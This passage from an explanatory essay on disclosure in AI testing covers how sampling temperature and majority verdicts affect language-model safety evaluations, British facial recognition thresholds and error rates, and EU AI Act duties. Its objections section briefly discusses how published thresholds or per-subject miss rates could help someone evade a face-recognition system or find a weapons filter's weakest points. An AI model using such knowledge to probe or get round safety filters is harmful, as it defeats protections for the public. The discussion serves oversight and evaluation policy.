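|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

To get more than 97% agreement, he recommends one answer at a temperature of 0, three at a low temperature, and more at higher ones. An evaluator who mixes answers from several temperatures needs ten. In his conclusion, he also gives a simpler minimum of three.

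This is a sensible starting point, but the data can't show that five answers are enough at a temperature of 1. Larsen had only five answers at each temperature, so comparing the majority of five with the majority of all the answers gives perfect agreement by definition. The data also come from one small model.

A majority verdict can hide a serious risk. If a model answers a request harmfully 20% of the time, three answers will all be harmless about half the time, and the majority of a much larger sample will almost certainly be harmless. A majority verdict therefore suits a test of what a model usually does with each request. For an any-of-k rate, the evaluator needs at least *k* answers per request. For an average harm rate, 3,000 different requests with one answer each are usually better than 300 requests with ten, because answers to the same request tend to be alike.

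### What researchers and governments disclose

Larsen discloses most of what the form requires in his own study. He lists the software versions, graphics processor, temperatures, seeds and maximum answer length, and states that he used no system prompt. He also gives the judges' instructions and temperatures. The main gap is the judges' error rates, because he compared two AI judges with each other and not with human labels. He tested no harmless requests either, so readers can't tell whether the model with the highest refusal rate was safer or just refused more requests of every kind.

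British practice varies even within one government department. Immigration Enforcement, part of the Home Office, publishes a record of each live face recognition deployment. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* now covers 18 deployments at the port of Holyhead up to February 2026, all at a threshold of 0.64. For each one, it lists the number of cameras, watchlist size, faces scanned, and correct and incorrect alerts.

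The cameras scanned 10,264 faces and produced two alerts, both correct. By the 3/*n* rule, the false alert rate is probably below 0.03%, which is within the College of Policing's limit of 0.1%. Outsiders can also ask why the record lists an intervention and an arrest or other outcome, but no alert, for two deployments in February. The record doesn't name the software, so the meaning of 0.64 is unclear.

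The Home Office would not disclose the threshold used for searches of the national police database. The National Physical Laboratory had already published the software's error rates at each setting, so anyone who knew the threshold could have looked up roughly how often a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery would return a stranger. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 found a sevenfold increase in correct matches after an update to the search algorithm. A lower threshold would also increase correct matches, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the setting stayed equally strict.

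The Home Office could avoid this problem by publishing the operating threshold for the Idemia algorithm in its planned national service. NPL (2025) analyzes demographic variation in that algorithm's false positives at thresholds below 3,052 and in its correct matches at thresholds above 3,981, so anyone could check the published threshold against those ranges.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk systems, including most systems for identifying people remotely by their faces, to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. The Act doesn't specifically require them to publish a curve or the threshold behind the accuracy figure. When the Act passed in 2024, the disclosure requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for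 uses such as face recognition.

Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, companies send the EU's AI Office a report on their most capable models that includes their safety evaluations. They may publish just a summary of the report, and can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

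### Objections to disclosure

Publishing a threshold could help people evade a system. Someone with a copy of the same face recognition software could try disguises until their score fell below the published number. The risk is smaller for a chatbot filter that doesn't reveal its scores, because a user can already find out what gets through by trying. An operator could publish its error rates and keep the threshold private, but if a laboratory has published the rates at every threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory did, readers could look up the threshold. Publishing a range instead of exact figures might then be a reasonable compromise. For a filter against weapons instructions, the company could publish the overall miss rate and give the rates for each subject only to the regulator, because those rates would show an attacker where the filter is weakest.

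Once a tester has saved a classifier's scores, calculating the error rates at another thousand thresholds takes almost no computation, so the extra work is a weak reason not to publish a curve. It is a better reason for language models, because most changes of setting require new answers. Suppose the evaluator in the invented test wanted to try four temperatures, two system prompts, two filter settings and three levels of reasoning effort on the 500 harmful requests. Testing every combination would take 48 runs of 5,000 answers each, or 240,000 answers. Starting from the default and changing one setting at a time would take eight runs, or 40,000 answers. This could miss a problem that appears only when two settings change together, but it would show which settings affect the results most.

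Companies may also say that their settings are trade secrets, but a company can disclose how a system performs without disclosing how it works. In NIST's tests, developers submit compiled software that NIST can run but not read, and Grother and colleagues publish the error rates next to the developers' names. NIST also withholds its test photos from developers, which makes it harder to tune software to the test. A chatbot's system prompt is a more plausible secret, since a competitor could copy it. The company could let an evaluator test the product without reading the prompt, as long as the report identifies the version and records when it changes.

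If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the company or police force can give it to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could then compare systems and check public claims, but outside researchers still could not. This works only if disclosure is compulsory and prompt. British police chiefs knew about the bias in their database searches more than a year before the Information Commissioner's Office did. After the results came out, William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, told Wilding and Boffey that "meaningful oversight requires transparency and the timely publication of relevant research".
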